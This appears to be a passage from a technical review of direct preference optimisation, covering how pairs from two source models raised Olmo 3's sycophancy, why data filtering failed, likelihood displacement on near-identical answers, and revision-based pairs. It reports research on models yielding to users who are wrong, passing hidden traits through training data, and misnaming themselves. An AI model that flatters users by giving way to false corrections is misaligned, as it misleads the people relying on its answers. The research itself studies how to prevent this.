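If the log-ratio explains the effect, the trained model should give way more often as ln(s_C/s_R) increases, where s_C and s_R are how often the chosen and rejected models give way on the two-turn test. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on the same prompts, using answers from different pairs of models within the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation between runs (R² = 0.76).

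However, that figure depends heavily on one model. Qwen3-0.6B almost never gave way (0.6%), so every pair that includes it has an extreme log-ratio. In the ten pairs without it, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.18. Some of those pairs are informative:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
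| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

The Qwen3 results in the table are the opposite of what the source models' own sycophancy would suggest. Preferring the slightly less sycophantic 14B model to the 4B model nearly doubled the SFT model's rate of 12.5%, and preferring the 4B model roughly halved it. Outside the OLMo 2 family, preferring the larger model always raised the rate and preferring the smaller one always lowered it. Perhaps preferring a larger model's answers teaches something else that makes a model more likely to revise its own. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in the OLMo 2 family preferring the larger model, which is less sycophantic, gave the lower rate. There is strong evidence that the choice of source models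 causes the effect, but the two-turn test doesn't fully capture the difference between them that matters.

### Why filtering fails

Blank and colleagues looked for pairs that teach sycophancy and found hardly any, so deleting them would remove little. Only 4% of the dataset's roughly 260,000 pairs were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs in the whole dataset. In those 11, both answers complied with the user, and the chosen one was simply better.

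They also checked whether the pairs rewarded agreement in general. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. On their face, the pairs should train a model to resist users who are wrong.

Next they tried to locate the signal inside the model. They averaged the difference between the internal activations of the SFT and DPO models on the test conversations, which gave a direction associated with the change in behaviour. They then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed most along that direction. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect, although in earlier work removing 30,000 this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

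Another method, logit-linear selection, scores each pair by how an instruction s changes a model's preference between the two answers:

$$w = \frac{\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)}{|y_c| + |y_r|}, \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here |y| is the length of an answer, and the instruction told the model to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring two-model pairs increased sycophancy by under 3 points compared with training on 25,000 random ones, and Olmo 3's own training settings produced no difference. Removing the highest-scoring pairs didn't help either. The same method did find sycophantic subsets in Tülu 2.5, an older dataset that did not come from a single pair of models.

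*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that such Tülu 2.5 subsets passed their trait to five models. It also presents SALVE, a detector that searches for a written instruction that would explain the preferences in a dataset. SALVE identified the hidden traits, but the subsets had been selected to carry them. A dataset like Olmo 3's, with a faint signal in every pair, would be a harder test.

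The derivation suggests why filtering is so ineffective. Even after the most suspicious pairs are deleted, the chosen answers all still come from the same model and the rejected answers all come from the same other model. Sycophancy also rose with the number of two-model pairs, reaching 14.3% with 10,000, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. This increase closely followed the model's improvement at ranking chosen answers above rejected ones.

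Blank and colleagues infer that a developer could delete over 70% of the full dataset without reducing sycophancy, because 75,000 pairs from the two Qwen models were enough for it to reach about 31%. This holds only if all the remaining pairs come from those two models. A random 30% of the full dataset would include fewer than 40,000 such pairs.

### Length and borrowed names

Training on two-model pairs can also make answers longer. In Curci and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B's answers were usually longer than Qwen3-0.6B's, by a median of 524 characters, and Qwen3-4B's were usually longer too. In their two OLMo 2 pairs, the larger model's answer was longer slightly less than half the time, so length bias depends on the models.

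Using a judge doesn't necessarily remove the difference in length. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the two-model pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This somewhat reduced accuracy on maths after DPO, but the model that began reinforcement learning with shorter answers did better by the end of it.

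In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about applying the two-model method to Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) list further side effects that research had not prepared them for. One was that a model introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Another was that a model did better on tests of hallucination but seemed to make things up more often in use, which they apparently attribute to length bias. They give no measurements of either effect.

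Models sometimes claim to be other models, which *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls identity confusion. The paper gives the example of Google's Gemini-Pro, which claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Training on another model's text is a plausible cause. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SFT on synthetic answers passes on the source model's recognisable habits, so a classifier could tell two models trained this way apart with 98.9% accuracy.

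The contrast between two Qwen models is a less likely source of the wrong names than Olmo 3's SFT data and judged pairs, which contained answers from many other models. Both Qwen models would presumably call themselves Qwen, so the log-ratio for that name should be small, and neither has an obvious reason to say ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Olmo 3's developers removed chosen answers that mentioned another model's identity but did not filter the rejected ones. This filter is sensible because a wrong name is easy to spot in a single answer, unlike a tendency to give way.

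### Other remedies

Using more source models helps, but the tests so far don't isolate its effect. Judged pairs from a pool of models raised Olmo 3's sycophancy by about 9 points, compared with about 26 for two-model pairs, and lowered Tülu 3's. Unlike the two-model data, however, the pooled data also used a judge. Curci and colleagues separated the effect of more models from that of the judge by testing a pool without one, but they measured only benchmark scores.

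Their analysis also shows that pooling should fail if better models tend to share a trait, because a judge that picks the best answers will then favour the trait as well. The models also have to vary within each kind of prompt. If one pair of models supplied all the maths answers and another all the code, each subject would keep its own bias, even if the two biases cancelled out over the whole dataset.

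Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's hidden preference can reach a model through the judge's scores, even when the training data contains none of the judge's text. They detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but came from another model or from different data, so the risk may be limited to closely related models.

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy. This only requires testing each model before generating data, but their results suggest it is unreliable. The two Llama models in the table above had nearly equal sycophancy rates, yet training on their answers still raised the trained model's rate from 12.5% to 21.9%. Testing the trained model after DPO is safer than testing its source models beforehand.

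The most successful remedy so far changes the training rather than the pairs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, confirmed that filtering barely helps. They then tried penalising individual answers, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training to account for the unwanted behaviour. Both reduced sycophancy only by also reducing the intended gains from DPO, much as a lower learning rate would.

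They had more success with a penalty on the DPO margin itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(z, v)^2\right]$$

Here z is the model's internal activation, v is a direction that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, ν measures how much the margin depends on that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still represent sycophancy, but it gains little by using it to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. With the best version of ν, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed at the SFT level. Other versions of ν did not work.

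The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, whereas Blank and colleagues had trained none larger than 8 billion. But a developer can apply it only to a trait that they already suspect and can find in the model's activations, so it doesn't protect against differences between the source models that nobody has thought to test for.

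## What DPO does when the two answers are nearly identical

The pairs described so far came from separate attempts at a prompt, so their wording usually differed throughout. Revising a flawed answer or damaging a good one produces two answers that share most of their tokens. Ideally, they differ only in the quality the developer wants to teach, so style and length reveal little about which answer is the chosen one. But training on such pairs with DPO can easily make the chosen answer less likely, which is called likelihood displacement, and sometimes a much worse answer becomes more likely instead.

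This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.4, so the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.513 even though both answers have become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a policy can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability.

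### Token by token

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one DPO step does when two answers differ by a single token in the middle.

The two answers are identical up to the first edited token. The gradients for these shared tokens cancel, so in this simplified account their probabilities don't change.

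At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding context is still the same. A DPO training step raises the chosen token's probability there and lowers the rejected token's, as intended.

After the edit, the tokens are the same again, but one context contains the error and the other doesn't, so the gradients no longer cancel completely. Let p_c and p_r be the model's next-token probabilities after the chosen and the rejected version of the edit, and let t be the token that both answers have next. The change in the chosen answer's log-probability at this position is proportional to

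$$(1 - p_c(t))\,(p_r(t) - p_c(t)) - \sum_{j \neq t} p_c(j)\,(p_r(j) - p_c(j))$$

Yuan and colleagues assume that the shared text is more likely after the correct version than after the incorrect one, and that every alternative to that text is less likely. Under this assumption, both parts of the formula lower the chosen answer's probability.

For example, suppose the shared token t has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen edit and 0.6 after the rejected one, and one other token has the remaining probability in each case. The change is 0.1 × (−0.3) − 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.06. If the two tokens at the edit were equally likely, the chosen one gains 1 on the same scale, so 17 shared tokens like t cancel the gain. A correction near the start of a long answer can therefore make the whole corrected answer less likely, even though the corrected token became more likely.

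Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small older model, by training it to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer's probability rose. It fell when the answers were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The trend matches the theory, but the theory is only approximate, since their gradient calculation implied that the chosen answer would not lose probability in either of the longer versions.

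### How similar is too similar

The same effect appears in the gradients of whole answers. As before, g_c and g_r are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. After one small DPO step, those log-probabilities change by about

$$\Delta_c \approx C\left(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta_r \approx C\left(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

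where C is a positive number that includes the learning rate. The inner product ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. Lowering the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one to that extent.

Suppose the chosen answer's gradient, g_c, has length 1 and the rejected answer's gradient, g_r, has length 1.1. (Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer.) If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the inner product is 0.55, so the chosen answer gains 0.45 and the rejected one loses 0.66. If the cosine is 0.95, as it might be for near-copies, the inner product is 1.045, and both answers lose probability, by 0.045 and 0.165 respectively.

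A different loss could give the two gradients unequal weights, d_c and d_r. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that the chosen answer holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls only if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

where ρ is the cosine, which they assume to be positive. Below this range both answers fall, and above it both rise. DPO always has a ratio of 1. In the example, the range runs from 0.55 to 2.2 when ρ is 0.5, but only from 1.045 to 1.158 when ρ is 0.95. As the gradients become alike, the range shrinks to a single point, so near-copies are hard to separate with any fixed weights.

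### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can move probability from the chosen answer to one with the opposite meaning. They gave models a statement and asked them to reply with one token indicating whether they agreed. After a round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

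| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Harmless gains | Harmful gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | – |

The harmful gains came from training on pairs of tokens with similar meanings. A language model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by how well that token's list of numbers matches the embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never", so whatever the two lists have in common cancels out.

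Suppose each list is a single number for how negative the token's meaning is: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is 2 − 3 = −1, so the step changes each token's score by −1 times its number. The score of "Never" falls by 3, the score of "No" falls by 2 and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has risen relative to both.

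This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' result, in which a single chosen token gained probability. For that case, they keep the hidden embedding fixed in their proof and train only the output layer, whereas Razin and colleagues let both change.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

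Here H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, respectively. A pair of identical answers scores 0, and a pair with little in common scores far below 0. Most scores above 0 come from pairs whose rejected answer is longer.

"Unintentional Unalignment" trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from ordinary preference datasets. The groups differed in their CHES score, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these losses. This corrects earlier work that blamed small edit distances, but the datasets probably contain few near-copies of the kind that revision produces,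 so the result may not hold for those pairs.

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request. A judge marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, so most pairs ranked one refusal above another. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests.

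### Tool calls that differ by a few tokens

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* while training models to call tools, which means writing structured requests to other programs. They used correct calls as the chosen answers and had a larger model insert an error into each to make the rejected one. In one pair, the user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. Both answers call the right two tools with the right data, but the rejected one also passes an unneeded setting, "n": 4, to the area tool.

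When Cui and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO, the gradient shrank towards zero, and the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect calls fell. They attribute the vanishing gradient to the two answers having almost the same probability, but that can't be the full explanation, because the DPO weight w is 0.5 when the margin is zero, and the gradients still differ at the edited tokens. The falling probability of correct calls is a clearer sign of trouble than the small gradient, which could equally mean that the pairs were easy, since the gradient also shrinks when a policy has learned to rank its pairs by a wide margin.

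Their fix was to replace DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which scores each answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_c\left[1 - \sigma(\hat r_c - z)\right] + \lambda_r\left[1 - \sigma(z - \hat r_r)\right]$$

Here r̂_c and r̂_r are the implicit rewards, and z is a reference point based on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The weights λ_c and λ_r can make the pull on the chosen answer stronger than the push on the rejected one. Cui and colleagues' argument depends on that imbalance. With equal weights, KTO's first step points in exactly the same direction as DPO's.

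After Cui and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on their pairs with KTO, its average score for choosing the right tools and settings rose from 64.7 to 73.4 over five benchmarks. They give no benchmark scores for the DPO models, or for SFT on the same correct calls. The result shows that their pairs are useful with KTO, but not how much DPO's failure would have lowered the scores.

### Raising the chosen answer directly

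The simplest remedy adds a term that rewards the policy for making the chosen answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, and λ sets its weight. Yuan and colleagues trained two models to summarise Reddit posts and found that plain DPO lowered the chosen answer's probability, while losses with a similar term raised it.

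DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues credit it to Pal and colleagues' *Smaug* (2024), which had reported falling probabilities on pairs with small edit distances. If ℓ_c and ℓ_r are the two log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta(\ell_c - \ell_r) - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_c)\right)$$

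In the example with log-ratios of −2 and −6, a λ of 0.5 subtracts 1 from the margin of 0.4. This raises the loss to about 1.04, above the 0.693 at the start of training, so lowering the probability of both answers no longer reduces the loss. Once the chosen answer is back at its original probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO again.

On near-identical pairs, both remedies can make the rejected answer more likely along with the chosen one. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the DPO-Positive penalty makes the pull on the chosen answer six times as strong as the push on the rejected one. That ratio is far above the range of 1.045 to 1.158 in the earlier example, so the rejected answer's probability would rise too. Chen, Wu and colleagues saw both probabilities rise with CPO, a loss that has an added likelihood term.

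A more basic problem is that both remedies depend on the chosen answer being worth making more likely. In a wrong-over-wrong pair, the likelihood term is SFT on a wrong answer. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that even raising the likelihood of better answers did not consistently improve performance, and that the likelihood term can push that likelihood too high.

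### Filtering and rebalancing

To remedy this, Razin and colleagues removed the pairs whose two answers had similar embeddings. They ranked their refusal pairs by a version of CHES that corrects for length and kept the lowest-scoring 5%. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO on the full dataset with an added SFT term. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

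The filter discards at least 85% of the data, which is a serious drawback when good pairs are scarce. It would also work against pairs deliberately made to differ only slightly, because the closest revisions would tend to have the highest scores. It suits datasets in which similar pairs occur by accident, such as two refusals of the same request.

Chen, Wu and colleagues keep all the pairs and rescale the two gradients during training so that their ratio stays near the middle of the allowed range, much as Yuan and colleagues had proposed in 2024. For Mistral-7B, the rescaling raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3 with plain DPO to 36.4. But plain DPO had left the model close to random guessing on two multiple-choice tests while its score on GSM8K's word problems stayed normal, so most of the gain probably came from repairing one failed run. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only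 from 44.8 to 45.3.

### Anchoring the loss to the quality of the data

None of these methods allows for a chosen answer that is worse than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed two losses for the two situations, again written with the implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c) + \sigma(\hat r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_c) - \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)$$

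APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and suits chosen answers that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's more, and suits chosen answers worse than the model's own.

Early in training, the APO losses give less control than their names suggest. When both rewards are zero, APO-zero's gradient points the same way as DPO's. Chosen and rejected rewards of −0.2 and −0.6 give an APO-zero loss of −0.096, while +0.2 and −0.2 give −0.100, so the loss barely differs between a falling chosen answer and a rising one. The difference becomes large only with larger rewards, with a loss of −0.05 for −3 and −7 compared with −0.76 for +2 and −2. APO-down initially pushes down only the rejected answer, though a near-identical chosen answer would tend to fall with it.

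D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested APO-zero and APO-down on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a dataset where about 80% of the chosen answers came from weaker models, APO-down raised the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers, by up to 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for DPO and 0.8 for APO-zero. APO-zero did best on pairs that GPT-4-turbo had made by revising the model's answers. On pairs of the model's own answers ranked by a judge, APO-zero had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the best average over all 18 checkpoints.

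D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test APO-down on pairs where both answers are wrong, though it looks like the natural choice for them. They also apply one loss to a whole dataset, but in a dataset of failed attempts, some chosen answers may well be better than the model's usual output and others worse.

### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the answers that gain probability are at least as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues suspect this is common in general instruction following, since DPO often works well there. A request for a summary has many good answers, so one can become less likely without loss to the user. But a tool call may have only one correct form, in which case almost any probability it loses goes to errors.

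The length of training matters too. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with SquaredPO, a loss that in effect raises β for an answer as its probability falls. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries with those it wrote before this training.

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
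|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one pass, chosen answers had lost more probability under DPO than under SquaredPO, yet DPO did slightly better, if anything. DPO's win rate then dropped steeply. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. This fits the view that displacement is harmful only when it is severe, but four passes may also have damaged the model in other ways. SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 50%, so it may have avoided harm largely because it barely changed the summaries' quality.

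With wrong-over-wrong pairs, a fall in the chosen answer's probability can even be desirable, provided that a better answer gains the lost probability. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that this does not always happen. They also trained the two chat models only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal, so every chosen answer was bad. The chosen answers lost probability, but the models refused less often than before.

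## Making the chosen answer by revising the rejected one

A developer who has only flawed answers can have a person or a model correct them. Each original becomes the rejected answer and its correction the chosen one, so no judge has to compare two unrelated attempts. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues described one version of this, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), in the same paper as their APO losses.

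The model being trained first answers a prompt. A stronger model, the reviser, then receives the prompt and answer with instructions to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needs no correction. The reviser reasons about what to change before writing the new version. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that were in the wrong format or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

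In this invented example, the prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The last row shows what the stronger model might write if it answered the prompt itself.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Rejected (the model's own) | 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40. Another 35 minutes makes it 16:05. |
| Chosen (the revision) | 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40. Another 35 minutes makes it 16:15. |
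| Stronger model's own answer | **Arrival: 16:15.** There are 20 minutes until 15:00, which leaves 75 minutes, or an hour and a quarter. |

The revision corrects the faulty sum in the rejected answer and changes nothing else. The stronger model's own answer is also correct, but it uses a different method, puts the result first and has bold text.

### Why a small difference should help

A preference label applies to a whole answer, so the model has to work out which of the differences earned it. This is called a credit assignment problem. Suppose the reward that training infers is a weighted sum of features f_k, such as correctness, length and use of bold text. Then a pair carries information only about

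$$r(y_c) - r(y_r) = \sum_k w_k\left[f_k(y_c) - f_k(y_r)\right]$$

A feature that is the same in both answers cancels out, so the label doesn't affect its weight w_k. If the answers differ only in correctness, correctness must explain the label, but if they also differ in method, layout and length, any of these differences could explain it.

If irrelevant differences between the two answers favour neither one, they average out over many pairs and only add noise. They do more harm when they are systematic, as in Curci and colleagues' pairs, whose chosen answers all came from one model.

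*SPaR* (2024) trains models to follow instructions by having the model search through many successive revisions of its own answers. The paper includes a small experiment that isolates the effect of irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected answers. In one test, a model had to generate sequences of characters. In one set of training pairs, the correct answers were also in capital letters, which had nothing to do with the task. The model trained on these pairs quickly learned to write capitals, but it did the task worse than a model trained on pairs without this difference.

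Real revisions are much less tidy than the train example. For comparison, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same prompts. In the on-policy dataset, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers from the model in training. In the off-policy dataset, the answers and verdicts came from UltraFeedback. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch and the model in training wrote the rejected one. The table shows the average token overlap (tokens in both answers as a share of tokens in either) and the average number of single-character edits that turn one answer into the other.

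| Pairs | Token overlap | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| On-policy, judged | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy, judged | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Stronger model's own answer chosen | 24.4% | 1,607 |

The published version of the paper explains that the off-policy answers needed few edits because they were shorter. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say the revised pairs have the best contrast by a wide margin. Measured by the overlap between the two answers in each pair, the margin is wide over pairs that use the stronger model's own answers, but small over pairs of separate answers from the same model.

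In an example from the paper, the original answer counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three. GPT-4-turbo corrects the number, but it also adds a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and removes a closing question to the user. The instruction to be more engaging encourages such changes, and if the reviser makes them habitually, they also become a systematic difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

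### Testing the revised pairs

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, SFT on the chosen answers alone, a paired version of KTO, and the two APO losses (APO-zero for chosen answers better than the model's own, APO-down for worse ones). They trained for 18 passes over the data and tested a checkpoint after each. The model started at 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, and the table shows the change in percentage points at the best checkpoint.

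| Pairs | DPO | KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +2.15 | +0.95 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| On-policy, judged | +4.00 | +2.45 | +0.65 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Off-policy, judged | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Stronger model's own answer chosen | −5.00 | −1.20 | +2.45 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The revised pairs gave the largest gain, but only with the APO-zero loss. With plain DPO, the judged on-policy pairs, which need no revision, did much better than the revised pairs.

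The first and last rows are the best evidence that a small contrast helps. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both, yet the revisions did better with all four losses that use the rejected answer. GPT-4-turbo's own answers did better with SFT, which ignores the rejected answer. So they were good answers to imitate, and the harm seems to have come from contrasting them with the weaker model's answers. However, a revision also keeps some of the weaker model's wording, which may make it easier for that model to learn from, whether or not the contrast is small.

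The gain of 7.65 points is probably too high, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, APO-zero on revised pairs gained 2.93 points and DPO lost 1.68. The best average gain on judged on-policy pairs was 1.60 points, with APO-down. MixEval-Hard has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. No one repeated the training runs with other seeds.

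They also tested every checkpoint on a second set of MixEval-Hard questions. Revised pairs with APO-zero again did best, with a best gain of 5.95 and an average of 4.39, but the best gain from judged on-policy pairs was close, at 5.35. This time DPO did about as well on revised pairs (best 5.05, average 2.77) as on judged on-policy pairs (best 5.20, average 2.71), so its earlier failure on revised pairs may be partly due to the first set of questions. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers, judged on-policy pairs with APO-down gained most, at 7.63 points, against 5.08 for revised pairs with APO-zero.

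The results by subject are also discouraging for anyone who wants to teach reasoning. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, the general-knowledge quiz, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. The model is unlikely to have learned that many facts from 29,000 pairs on other subjects, so it may instead have learned to state more clearly the facts it already had. The MMLU score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The maths scores rose by 16 to 20 points, but the two maths sets contributed only 38 questions.

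### Edits by people

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that revision works only if the revised answer is better than the original. The revised answer does not have to be correct, only less wrong. But the reviser has to find the error and fix it without adding a worse one. The filters that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe checked only format and length, not whether the answer had improved.

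People are the most obvious revisers where models are unreliable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the image-reading part of Llama 3, Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and could then correct inaccuracies in it. Editing was optional because it reduced the number of pairs collected. Annotators edited the preferred answer, not the rejected one, so the final pair still contains two separate attempts that differ by more than a minimal correction.

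Translators produce closer pairs in their ordinary work when they correct machine translations. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) points out that the preference labels are reliable because the translator wrote each correction to improve on the machine's version. SFT on the corrections followed by preference training gave the best results.

A user who edits a draft from a writing or coding assistant also creates a pair. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note that the user may improve the answer only partly, so an edit can work as the chosen answer but be a poor target for SFT.

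They also ask when DPO is justified on such data. The Bradley–Terry model describes people comparing two answers that already exist, but an editor writes one of them in response to the other. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′. The key assumption is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

where π\* is the policy that DPO should find. If users turn A into B 6% of the time and B into A 2% of the time, the ideal policy must be three times as likely to write B as A. A pair containing y and y′ can arise in two ways, because the model could have drafted either one. The probability that y′ is the edited version is then

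$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

with the prompt x left out for brevity. Apart from the scale factor β, this is the formula that DPO assumes.

The assumption is reasonable for users who edit only what bothers them, but less so for a model that tends to make certain edits regardless of whether they help. If a model often adds headings and never removes them, its revisions would make headings look almost infinitely valuable, whatever readers think of them.

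### Marking faults without fixing them

Writing a correction takes more effort than pointing out a fault, so CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, split the work between people and the model. Annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked in 277 long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked reasons from a list. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, producing 1,303 small revisions. Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark and compare two answers, and 419 seconds to compare them without marking.

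The table compares models trained on different pairs from this data. To produce the Elo scores, either four people or an LLM judge compared the models' answers head to head. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

| Training | Pairs | Elo (people) | Elo (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the fully revised answers | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by people | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
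| Original and its first revision | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and its full revision | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of single revisions | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single revisions | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

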